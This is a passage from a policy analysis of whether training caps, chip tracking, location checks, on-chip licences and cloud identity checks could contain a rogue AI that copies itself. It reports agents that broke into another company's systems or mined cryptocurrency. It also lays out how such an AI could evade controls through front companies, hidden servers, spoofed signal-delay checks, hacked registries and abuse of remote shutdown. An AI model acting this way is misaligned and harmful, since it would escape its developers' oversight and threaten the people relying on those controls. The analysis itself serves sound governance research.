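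These agents accessed another company's computers, but their weights never left OpenAI's hardware, and according to Ball they didn't try to copy the weights or obtain other compute. He calls them rogue but not "sovereign" because, as a last resort, someone could have found the machines and shut them down. At 2 to 20 copies per H100e, 1,200 agents would need 60 to 600 H100e, or perhaps four times as many for a model that takes as much compute to run as GPT-5.5. Even 2,400 H100e is less than 0.2% of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. An AI that stays on its developer's hardware can therefore assemble a large group of agents without using a noticeable share of the chips.

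### A forecast of 100,000 rogue AIs

The *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a scenario that departs from *AI 2027* in mid-2026, forecasts a much faster spread. In this scenario, a company develops the first AI that can survive on its own in early 2026, and about six months later someone releases an equally capable open-weight model. People then send out copies with some starting cryptocurrency and instructions to earn more. By November 2026, about 100,000 copies are running. About 70% work mainly to earn money, 20% carry out cyberwarfare, mostly with resources from states, and 3% have destructive goals. The number of copies reaches a million in early 2027.

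At the same rate, 100,000 copies would need 5,000 to 50,000 H100e. That is at most 0.3% of the world's operating stock at the end of 2025, so a shortage of chips wouldn't rule out running that many. Renting them would cost between $110 million and $1.8 billion a year, which is a lot for agents that started with a little cryptocurrency, though states or other people would pay for some of them.

By early October 2026 there was no public sign of such a population. The scenario was more accurate about models' abilities than about their numbers, since by May open-weight models could break into easy targets and copy themselves. Some rogue copies may be running unnoticed, but 100,000 of them would probably have left traces in providers' accounts and in reports from victims. A more likely explanation is that models can copy themselves onto a badly protected server but still can't earn a steady income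 or keep their access for months. In UK AISI's tests, too, the models were weakest at the later steps.

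## Do limits on training help once a dangerous model exists?

Limits on training help much less after a dangerous model exists than before. A compute cap can prevent or delay the dangerous model, but an AI that has a copy of its own weights can run, earn money and copy itself without more training. The cap then restricts only the successor that the AI might train and the better models that human developers might build and the AI might take. Governments could also restrict running the model, but those rules would have to cover single servers and perhaps gaming computers.

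### Why running a model is harder to restrict

According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few chips can run it afterwards. The chips in a training run all work on one set of weights, so they have to exchange results constantly over fast connections, usually for weeks or months. Copies of a finished model only need to communicate if they are working together. Inspectors can therefore look for training in a few very large buildings, but to find copies they might have to search for hundreds of ordinary servers.

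Ordering a developer to delete the dangerous model wouldn't solve the problem, because developers save many versions of the weights on many machines during training, and a file of about 1 TB is easy to copy. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, since a government can't prove to a rival that no copy is left. He rates the creation of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, whereas governments could recover from flaws in chip monitoring. His definition of "dangerous" includes a model that could substantially help to build a catastrophic one, so this nearly irreversible step may happen before any AI looks threatening.

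In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) treat restricting training, inference and post-training (further training of a finished model) as separate abilities that governments need. They argue that if a dangerous system already exists, governments have to focus on restricting inference. Both papers come from MIRI, which wants an international halt to progress toward superhuman AI, so it has a reason to stress the dangers of waiting. But Sastry and colleagues, who weren't arguing for a halt, also found that policing a model's use is much harder than policing its training.

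### The legal thresholds and a stricter proposal

Governments have so far used training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. An American executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological data. It ended in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶. Both were in force in May 2026, according to Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

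Neither law caps training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, contains a draft treaty that would. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Inspectors would have to approve and monitor training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Every cluster above 16 H100e, or with more than 1,280 GB of fast memory, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this doesn't exist yet.

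| Rule | Line | Above the line | What a rogue AI could still do below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The developer must test the model for safety | Run any model, and train one with 2.5 times the compute of DeepSeek-R1 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | The developer must meet transparency rules and report incidents, with fines of up to $1 million | Run any model, and train one with more compute than GPT-5 |
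| Draft treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP, and 16 H100e per cluster | A ban on the run, and inspection of the cluster | Run existing models at small sites, and do training runs of up to 10²² FLOP |

The comparisons use estimates of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. The old federal threshold was the same as California's, so it would have left the same margin. A rogue AI probably wouldn't file a safety report if it crossed one of these thresholds, so the two laws could stop it only by making its original developer more careful.

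The treaty would do more, but it would still leave a rogue AI able to work. Its limit of 16 H100e allows enough memory to hold all of Kimi K2.6 at 8 bits per parameter, with 280 GB to spare. At the middle estimate of 15 human-equivalents per H100e, each site of that size could do the work of about 240 people. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so the limit would make training a strong model at one unregistered site slow. They allow inference on existing models because those models seemed safe enough in 2025. They say governments would need far more invasive controls if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe by running.

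### What a thousand chips could train

Suppose a rogue AI has 1,000 H100e in one place and wants to train a successor. Training runs reach only part of an H100's peak speed of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Scher and colleagues call 50% realistic but optimistic, while Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes 30% for a leading data center. The time needed is

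time = total FLOP / (1,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × utilization)

| Size of the run | At 50% utilization | At 30% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 12 days | 20 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 117 days | 195 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.2 years | 5.3 years |

At the rental prices Air and colleagues give, the 10²⁵ run would cost $7 million to $19 million. Someone would also have to keep the machines working. Meta reported 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, 1,000 chips would have a failure about every two days.

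The 10²⁶ run would make no sense even if nobody tried to stop it. When algorithms improve quickly, a shorter run that starts later can produce a better model by the same date. Rahman uses a formula from earlier work for the longest run worth doing:

*T* = 1 / (*g*ₕ + *g*ₛ + *g*ᵢ)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending, as natural logarithms. If the AI's chip stock is fixed and only its software improves, threefold a year, the formula gives 1 / ln 3 years, or about 11 months. In that time 1,000 H100e can do 1.7 to 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The AI would therefore stay far below California's threshold because it has too few chips, and it could exceed the European one by at most a factor of three.

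Even the 10²⁵ FLOP run might not be worthwhile for the AI. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and anyone can download it for free. To gain from a run of that size, the AI would need much better methods than Moonshot's, or a strong reason to want a successor it had shaped itself. The run would also occupy chips that could otherwise run about 15,000 human-equivalents. Post-training its existing weights seems more worthwhile, because a run at the treaty's limit of 10²³ FLOP would take only one or two days.

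Capping everyone else's training may affect the rogue AI more than capping its own. Open-weight models would improve more slowly, and laboratories would have fewer strong models for it to steal. This would slow an AI that mostly downloads what others release. If the AI improves on its own, the cap would mainly hold back competitors that might otherwise outclass it.

### What a FLOP count misses

Training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and the training program adjusts its weights to favour those that worked. Most of the computation goes into the attempts, which are inference. INTELLECT-2, which the start-up Prime Intellect trained with chips scattered across the internet, used four times as much compute for the attempts as for adjusting the weights. An inspector who counted only the weight adjustments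 would record a fifth of the total. The draft treaty classes reinforcement learning as training, but inspectors would still have to recognise the attempts on chips that seem to be serving customers.

Some improvements involve no training, such as longer reasoning or a better harness. The treaty's restrictions on AI methods do not cover methods that leave the weights unchanged, such as better prompts. Barnett accepts that longer reasoning could make a model dangerous, but he notes that if this took a lot of compute, it could happen only on the large clusters that governments already monitored. That seems right for a single very hard problem, but less so for an AI solving many small problems at separate sites.

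Compute thresholds also become outdated. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 estimates ranged from 61 to 528, depending on how much companies invest and how many compete. The first such model, xAI's Grok 3, came out in February 2025. Regulators who can't examine hundreds of models would want to raise the threshold, but as algorithms improve, training a dangerous model takes less compute, which is a reason to lower it.

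The treaty's limit on clusters has the same problem. Scher and colleagues note that if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the largest cluster that governments can safely leave unmonitored shrinks just as fast. At that rate, it would shrink from 16 H100e to one in about two and a half years. They would therefore ban research into more efficient training, and they think inspectors could verify the ban by interviewing the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do such research. But interviewing people would not reveal research done by a rogue AI. If the AI could do the research itself, the ban would slow it only by leaving it fewer published results to copy.

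### Training over the internet

Much of the case for training caps rests on the belief that a large training run needs a large data center, and new methods are weakening this belief. Chips usually share results after every batch of data. With the newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to several hundred batches before combining its changes with those from the other sites, so ordinary internet connections can be enough.

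*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large companies that link their own data centers and communities that pool chips over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. A rogue AI without giant data centers couldn't do this, so the pooled networks are the better comparison.

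Those networks are growing fast but are still small. Epoch AI put the largest runs up to December 2025 at between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute behind Grok 4. These were Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 (10 billion parameters), Pluralis Research's Protocol Model (8 billion) and Nous Research's Consilience (40 billion). Covenant-72B followed in 2026, with 72.7 billion parameters and 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Rahman calls it the largest published run with this kind of infrequent sharing. Its chips spent 94.5% of their time computing instead of waiting for data, and the model matched Meta's Llama 2 70B of 2023 after training on far fewer tokens. The 1,000 H100e in the example would need six to nine days to do the same number of operations in one place.

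Spreading a training run across sites wastes some compute. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the pattern continued, which nobody has tested, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as one. The loss was modest for INTELLECT-1, which performed about as well as an Alibaba model that used a similar amount of compute at about the same time.

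Epoch AI thinks the main obstacle to larger decentralized training runs is finding enough chips. The compute used in these runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against 5-fold for frontier models. If both trends held, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doesn't expect the trends to hold that long. At its peak, the volunteer project Folding@home had enough computing power for a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, and an AI network with as much money behind it as Bitcoin's machines could reach 3 × 10²⁷. From such comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that today's networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold but probably won't reach the frontier this decade.

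Rahman estimates that a well-funded developer could exceed every existing or proposed threshold with sites too small to require registration, though his model extrapolates far beyond published experiments. Spreading chips across sites means a rogue AI doesn't need them all in one building, but it doesn't give the AI any more chips. The largest active network that Epoch AI found had about as much useful speed as the 1,000 H100e in the example. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, argues more broadly that AI compute is just distributed computing, and that governing it would take an unrealistic degree of control over computing in general. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats this as the strongest sceptical position and accepts that frontier training could become hard to detect within a decade.

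### What would limit running copies

A limit on the total number of chips would directly constrain a rogue AI that already has its weights, because half the chips can run only half as many copies. The treaty's limit applies to each cluster, so it would have little effect on an AI spread across many small sites. A limit on each owner's total would be stricter, but an AI that rents chips under dozens of names would look like dozens of owners. Governments could also limit the world's total. Barnett and colleagues describe a moratorium on making new AI chips, which rival states could verify because only a few dozen advanced factories make them. Existing chips last a few years, so the stock would gradually shrink, reducing the supply of AI services for everyone.

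Chips that can only do inference restrict training. Barnett and colleagues say these chips need significant work before they can be deployed. Scher and colleagues suggest linking ordinary chips with slow cables to get a similar effect sooner, since the training methods of 2025 needed much more bandwidth than inference. A rogue AI could easily run copies of itself on either kind of hardware, but it couldn't easily train a successor. The cables will restrict training less as methods for training over slow connections improve.

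Metered chips would report or limit how many operations they do, whatever the job. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes something similar. An international agency would receive reports of chip use and oversee both training and running AI, and it could lower the limits as algorithms improved. This would limit how much computation a rogue AI could do. But a meter counts operations without identifying their purpose, so an allowance small enough to hold back a rogue AI would also hold back a customer-service chatbot.

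Barnett's other option is to let chips run only approved models, which fits the problem better because a rogue AI's weights wouldn't be on the list. Governments would have to enforce this on the chips themselves, with technology that isn't ready, and cover every cluster able to run the dangerous model. Companies that adapt models would probably need approval for each version. A rogue AI could also still send requests to an approved model like any other customer.

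A training cap would change little for most people at first. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any individual would reach the treaty's limit, and existing chatbots would keep running. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data center and use them remotely. The main loss would be the better models that developers would otherwise have trained. Controls on inference would affect far more people. Gaming cards can run models that are only about a year behind the frontier, so rules that cover every dangerous copy might eventually have to cover home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. Barnett and colleagues list limits on sales of personal computers and gaming cards as an option, but they say there are no working prototypes for monitoring or restricting such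 hardware.

In an emergency, governments could ration AI chips or switch them off. The treaty would require owners to turn off any monitored chips that inspectors couldn't verify. Barnett treats this as a last resort because it would end the economic benefits of running AI. Switching off all chips would also stop services unrelated to frontier models, and those services use about half of the world's AI compute or more. Rationing could keep hospitals and security teams supplied while cutting off unidentifiable customers, which would hinder an AI running on rented chips. It wouldn't stop an AI on a hidden server, and it would have to leave enough chips for the people searching for that server. Governments would also have no clear point to end the rationing, since nobody can prove that every copy of the weights is gone.

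## Could tracking chips keep them out of a rogue AI's reach?

Chip tracking could make it harder for a rogue AI to gather a large hidden cluster through front companies. It would do almost nothing to stop an AI from running on chips that stay with their registered owners. The tracking tools of late 2026 exist to keep chips out of China, so they mostly check which country a chip is in, which may not matter to a rogue AI.

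### From the factory to the scrapyard

The easiest time to record a chip is when it leaves the factory. Samar Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that fewer than two dozen factories could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. Nvidia already fuses secret keys into each H100, which let the chip prove its identity over a network. The memo *Policy Actions For Reliable And Robust AI Compute Governance* proposes that manufacturers register every chip and that owners report each transfer. An entry might contain a serial number, the buyer's identity and the place where the chip will run, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

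Records become less reliable once the chip is sold. It may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each handover gives smugglers an opportunity (Tavenner, *Should We Track AI Chips?*, 2026). American companies design most AI chips but have them made abroad, so American police rarely see the shipments. In 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Devices packed with a shipment are of little use after someone unpacks the chips.

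Resales are harder to track than first sales. Unless owners have to report transfers, a registry will still list the first buyer, so a rogue AI's front company could buy used servers from a failed start-up without appearing in it. Inspectors can count chips once they are installed, and Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose their chip imports and power use. Someone also has to confirm that retired chips were destroyed. Otherwise an owner could write off working chips as scrap and sell them without a record.

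Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware on a four-step scale: "currently deployable" (working systems exist), "near-term" (only engineering is missing), "requires R&D" (plausible, but with no working prototype), and "speculative" (only a concept). The table shows these ratings over the life of a chip.

| Stage | What someone could record or check | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Serial number and first owner, in a registry | Near-term |
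| Sale and resale | Reported transfers | Near-term |
| Sale and resale | Suspicious trade flows in customs data | Currently deployable |
| Installation | Inspectors count chips on site | Currently deployable |
| Use | Location, through signal delay measured by software | Near-term |
| Use | Location, with hardware that resists tampering | Requires R&D |
| Use | Amount of computation, with a meter on the chip | Requires R&D |
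| Use | Permission to run, with a licence that expires | Requires R&D |
| Scrap | Destruction, entered in the registry | Near-term |

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip could report its position by GPS, but researchers have built equipment that fakes GPS signals for about $200. Measuring signal delay is harder to cheat. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the landmark times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so

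maximum distance in km = 200 × one-way delay in ms

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 6 milliseconds, or 3 each way. The chip is then at most 600 km away, which rules out China but not Malaysia.

A slow reply proves much less, because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. According to IAPS, signals take about as long on average between Seoul and Shanghai as between Seoul and Bratislava, which is nine times as far away. The method can therefore show that a chip is near a landmark, but not that it is far away. The result is accurate to between 10 and 1,000 km, depending on the network and the number of landmarks.

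The method can fail in several ways:

- Honest chips may fail the test. A cautious regulator would assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, since nobody can beat that. The same delay then allows a distance half as large again, and IAPS estimates that the check might fail to confirm honest chips in more than half of cases.
- An owner can lease a private fibre line, which carries signals faster than the public internet, to make a chip seem closer to a landmark. IAPS puts the cost of such a line from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdansk in Poland at $7,800 to $117,000 a month.
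- An owner can delay replies. In one experiment, researchers shifted the apparent location of a machine by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of avoiding detection.
- A hacker can take over the landmarks. Controlling a third of them can shift a location by about 700 km.
- Someone who holds the chip might extract its secret key and answer from another machine. Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small physical differences instead, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. Their method re-identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests.

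IAPS still recommends the method, which it expects to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It compares location checks to a spam filter, which is useful even though skilled spammers get past it. Researchers at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and in all of them signal-delay checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did.

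These results are about keeping chips out of a forbidden country. A rogue AI could put its chips in a warehouse 10 km from the address in the registry, and they would probably pass the check. Even an exact address wouldn't reveal who uses the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server that could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for someone with ties to China.

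### Meters, licences and off-switches

Controls built into a chip would restrict what its holder can do with it. In one design Ansari describes, engineers scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of logic that the chip needs. Each block holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. When the allowance runs out, the block stops its logic and the chip fails, unless a regulator has sent a new signed licence. A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. In another scheme, a chip with an expired licence drops to 1% of its normal speed.

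A cheaper option is to use the counters that H100s already have for operations and data traffic. Ansari considers this the weakest protection, because engineers built them to find faults and software can access them. A separate guard processor in a sealed case, which could destroy its secrets if someone opened the case, would be easier to protect, but nobody knows how much it would slow the chip.

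On-chip meters, cryptographic proof of what a training run did, and built-in off-switches are the controls that matter most for an international treaty, but they are also the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the meters, and that the meters would take another 4 years to spread widely enough. If work began at the end of 2026, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If the compute needed to train a model of a given ability kept falling threefold a year, it would fall about 400-fold by mid-2032.

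Proof of training would do little to stop an AI that only wants to run copies of itself, but licences could. How well licences would hold up depends on what kind of attacker the AI is. Ansari distinguishes companies that look for software flaws, well-funded groups that can attack individual chips with commercial laboratory equipment, and states that can take chips apart. A capable AI might match a state at finding software flaws but would need people for the laboratory work. Physical attacks don't scale well, because someone has to work on each chip. A software flaw could unlock every chip of the same model, so flaws in the licence software are probably the greater risk.

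### What the law required in December 2026

No American law required chip tracking in early December 2026, but Congress was close to passing one. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. On 3 December, the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century.

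The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Signal-delay checks would qualify, but so would periodic inspections. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the blogger Laiba Rehman objects that inspections must be random or at very short notice, because owners can otherwise move the evidence before inspectors arrive. The bill doesn't require remote shutdown. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, claims that the bill forbids kill switches, but the sentence it quotes only says that they aren't required.

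The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have covered far more sales by requiring licences for advanced AI chips worldwide, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. A new rule formally withdrew it on 19 November 2026 (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). The withdrawal also ended a control on the export of advanced model weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

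The new rule is in force, though the department is taking comments on it until January 2027. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies. It also requires them for chips going to any data center that rents out large amounts of compute, about 750 H100s or more according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), to companies based in China and other embargoed countries. All these rules sort buyers by country, and a rogue AI could work through a front company in a country with looser restrictions.

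Nvidia was developing software to check its chips' location before any law required it. The company planned to release it first as an optional update for Blackwell chips and was exploring support for the two older generations, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

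On 30 November Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for some AI cloud companies outside the United States and promised to check customers' sites after delivery. The software covers more than 100,000 data-center chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. If all of those were Blackwell chips, they would provide less than 1% of the computing power that manufacturers had probably sold by mid-2026, which was roughly equal to that of 32 million Nvidia H100 chips.

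### What smuggling shows

Smuggling into China is the best available measure of how well governments can keep chips from a determined buyer. It tests licences, customs checks and tips but not location software, which hardly anyone had to use before December 2026. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate that 140,000 advanced chips were smuggled in 2024, equal to 10% of China's training capacity, with a high-end figure of 40%. Tavenner's article gives an estimate of over 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together. If the two estimates are comparable, smuggling more than doubled in 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling through 2025 is the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips, about 3% of all the AI compute sold worldwide by then.

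Prosecutors allege very large sums, which the last column in the table converts into numbers of chips at $37,500 per chip. That was the average price in a deal described in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, in which smugglers sent 8,000 chips to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. The estimates are probably too high for cases that involve complete servers, which cost more per chip.

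| Case | Alleged value | Rough number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling rings charged in 2025 | over $160 million | 4,300 |
| Three people charged in March 2026 | $2.5 billion | 67,000 |
| One man arrested on 1 October 2026 | over $300 million | 8,000 |
| Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation | at least $7.5 billion | 200,000 |

The $2.5 billion figure comes from the press report *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. It apparently refers to the case in which prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, described in Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that the man arrested in October allegedly used shipping papers for Malaysia and Singapore, and it also covers the Megaspeed allegations.

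The three criminal cases add up to about 80,000 chips, less than a fifth of the 450,000. Investigators may have found a larger share, because there have been more than ten known schemes and the periods don't match exactly. The estimates also depend partly on the known cases. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET compares smuggling to an iceberg, because researchers have to guess how much remains hidden. He says enforcement aims to break up large smuggling rings, and he considers complete prevention impossible.

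A rogue AI wouldn't need a large smuggling ring. At $37,500 each, 1,000 chips cost $37.5 million, less than a quarter of the value of the smallest case in the table. But the smugglers had some advantages over a rogue AI. They could sign contracts and meet suppliers in person, and American police couldn't reach the chips once they arrived in China.

### Which purchases would tracking catch?

Tracking would work best against an AI that tries to buy thousands of new data-center chips. Its front company would have to give an address, which inspectors could visit. If the chips were supposed to check in regularly and stopped, investigators would have their serial numbers and the name of the last known buyer. They could then question the people who received and installed the chips. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to create a whistleblower programme for chip smuggling, according to NTD's *Senate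 Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026). Such a programme could also help against a rogue AI, since an accomplice might report it.

Even if tracking doesn't find the chips, it can make them more expensive, which could stop the growth of an AI with a thin profit margin. Feldgoise thinks nobody can know how many smugglers the added cost would deter.

Chips sold before the tracking requirement starts are the biggest gap. If the Chip Security Act becomes law in December 2026 and the Commerce Department uses the full year, the requirement will start in late 2027. If sales keep growing at their recent rate, manufacturers will have sold the equivalent of about 135 million H100s by then. Those chips would make up 38% of the total ever sold a year later and 15% after two years, but nearly all of them would still exist. A rogue AI that wants 1,000 chips needs less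 than one in 100,000 of them, so their falling share matters little until they wear out.

Software updates could close part of this gap. H100s and Blackwell chips, which made up about half of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, have the security features that a location check needs. However, owners would have to install the update, and a rogue AI's accomplices wouldn't. Regulators would notice the missing reports only if they already had those chips in a registry and expected them to report.

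The bill also covers only chips sent to foreign countries, while most new AI compute goes to the United States. An AI with an American front company could therefore buy chips there that the bill doesn't cover, even long after the old chips were gone.

Gaming cards, which can run models about a year behind the frontier, would be even harder to track. Shops sell them to millions of people, and Nvidia's tracking software is for data centers. Registering every card would create a record of what ordinary people own, and buyers could still resell their cards for cash.

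A rogue AI may not need to buy chips. If it runs on its developer's hardware, or on a server it has hacked, every chip is where the registry says it is and belongs to the registered owner. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face and the ROME agent that mined cryptocurrency both ran on chips like these. The registry also stays accurate if the AI rents chips, so catching a rogue customer is up to the cloud provider.

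### When the AI attacks the controls

A tracking system runs on computers that a rogue AI with strong hacking skills might break into. It could then change entries in the registry, take over landmarks or steal the keys that sign licences. Keeping copies of the registry in several places and comparing them with inspectors' counts would make false entries easier to find. If the system only kept records, the damage would be limited, since investigators would lose information but the chips would keep working.

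Remote shutdown adds risk, because anyone who controls it can turn off other people's chips. A rogue AI could use it to disable the chips of laboratories and security teams hunting it, or threaten to do so. If chips stop when their licences expire, it might be able to shut them down without stealing a key, by blocking the renewal messages for long enough. Errors could also shut down chips. At the failure rate IAPS considers possible, a system that switched off every chip whose location it couldn't confirm might switch off half of the chips belonging to honest owners.

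One proposal is to let chips run only if a group of governments signs a licence. If all of them must sign, a rogue AI would find it very hard to license its own chips, but it could block everyone's licences by breaking into a single government's system. If a majority is enough, it would have to break into about half of the systems to do either. Longer-lasting licences would give defenders more time to restore a broken system, but stolen chips would also keep running for longer.

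Politics may keep such a system from being built. Chinese regulators have questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States a way into Chinese systems, and Nvidia denies that they could. Ansari rates remote shutdown as politically speculative because it would give a few chip-producing states power over everyone else's computers.

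## Would identity checks by cloud providers stop a rogue AI renting chips?

Identity checks would make renting chips slower, riskier and somewhat more expensive for a rogue AI, but they probably wouldn't stop it from renting a few servers. Most proposals wouldn't check a customer that small. If governments extended the checks to everyone who rents an eight-chip server, the AI would need a convincing false identity or a human helper for each account. Criminals use both methods to get past banks' checks, even though banks have been checking customers for decades.

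### What a provider would have to do

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules come from banking. Before a bank opens an account, it must verify the customer's identity. If the customer is a company, the bank usually must also identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. Afterwards the bank watches for unusual transactions and reports suspicious ones to the authorities.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed similar duties for American companies that rent out AI chips. At the time, these companies didn't have to verify their customers. The government would set a threshold for the total number of computing operations a customer uses, which providers could easily apply because they already track chip-hours for billing. For customers above the threshold, a provider would have to verify identities,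 look for signs of fraud, keep records, and report anyone who fitted a high-risk profile set by the government. The government could also tell a provider to refuse a customer.

In a footnote, Egan and Heim consider AI agents that behave like a computer worm and look for more compute to copy themselves. They want providers to check that every customer is a legitimate legal entity, so that an AI can't open an account by itself. But their scheme covers the development of AI models and leaves inference to possible later rules, so it wouldn't apply to an escaped AI that rented chips only to run more copies of itself.

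In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) examined which duties cloud providers could already carry out. They thought rigorous identity checks were probably feasible for large customers. Providers can easily close an account because they control the machines, but they couldn't shut down a particular model wherever customers run it, because that would require looking at customers' code or data. So even if a developer told every cloud company which model had escaped, the companies would have to find the accounts running it some other way before they could close them.

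### Where the law stands

According to BIS, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, an executive order of January 2021 told the department to propose know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud companies because hackers were using their servers. The department proposed a rule three years later. As Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers* describes it, the rule would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers' identities, keep records, and report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, listed the rule as proposed but not enacted as of March 2025. Even in force, the rule would have let a rogue AI avoid the checks by posing as an American customer.

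The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate the renting of export-controlled chips over the internet, as it already regulates their shipment. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (CM Trade Law, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The Senate hadn't passed it by 17 November (Mint, *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*), and the bill will lapse if it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027. The Act wouldn't itself require identity checks, but Tang and Tran (*A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026) expect that BIS would need them to use its new power. IAPS supports the Act in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* but considers the Senate version's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow.

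Without the Act, BIS issued a rule in November 2026 on data centers that rent large amounts of compute to companies from China and other embargoed countries. The rule counts computing power across linked data centers and includes access through intermediaries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Foreign data centers that already serve such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to say that renting out computing capacity wasn't subject to export rules, and that it had supported the Act, apparently because it thought it needed the new power. Companies could cite both facts to challenge the rule in court.

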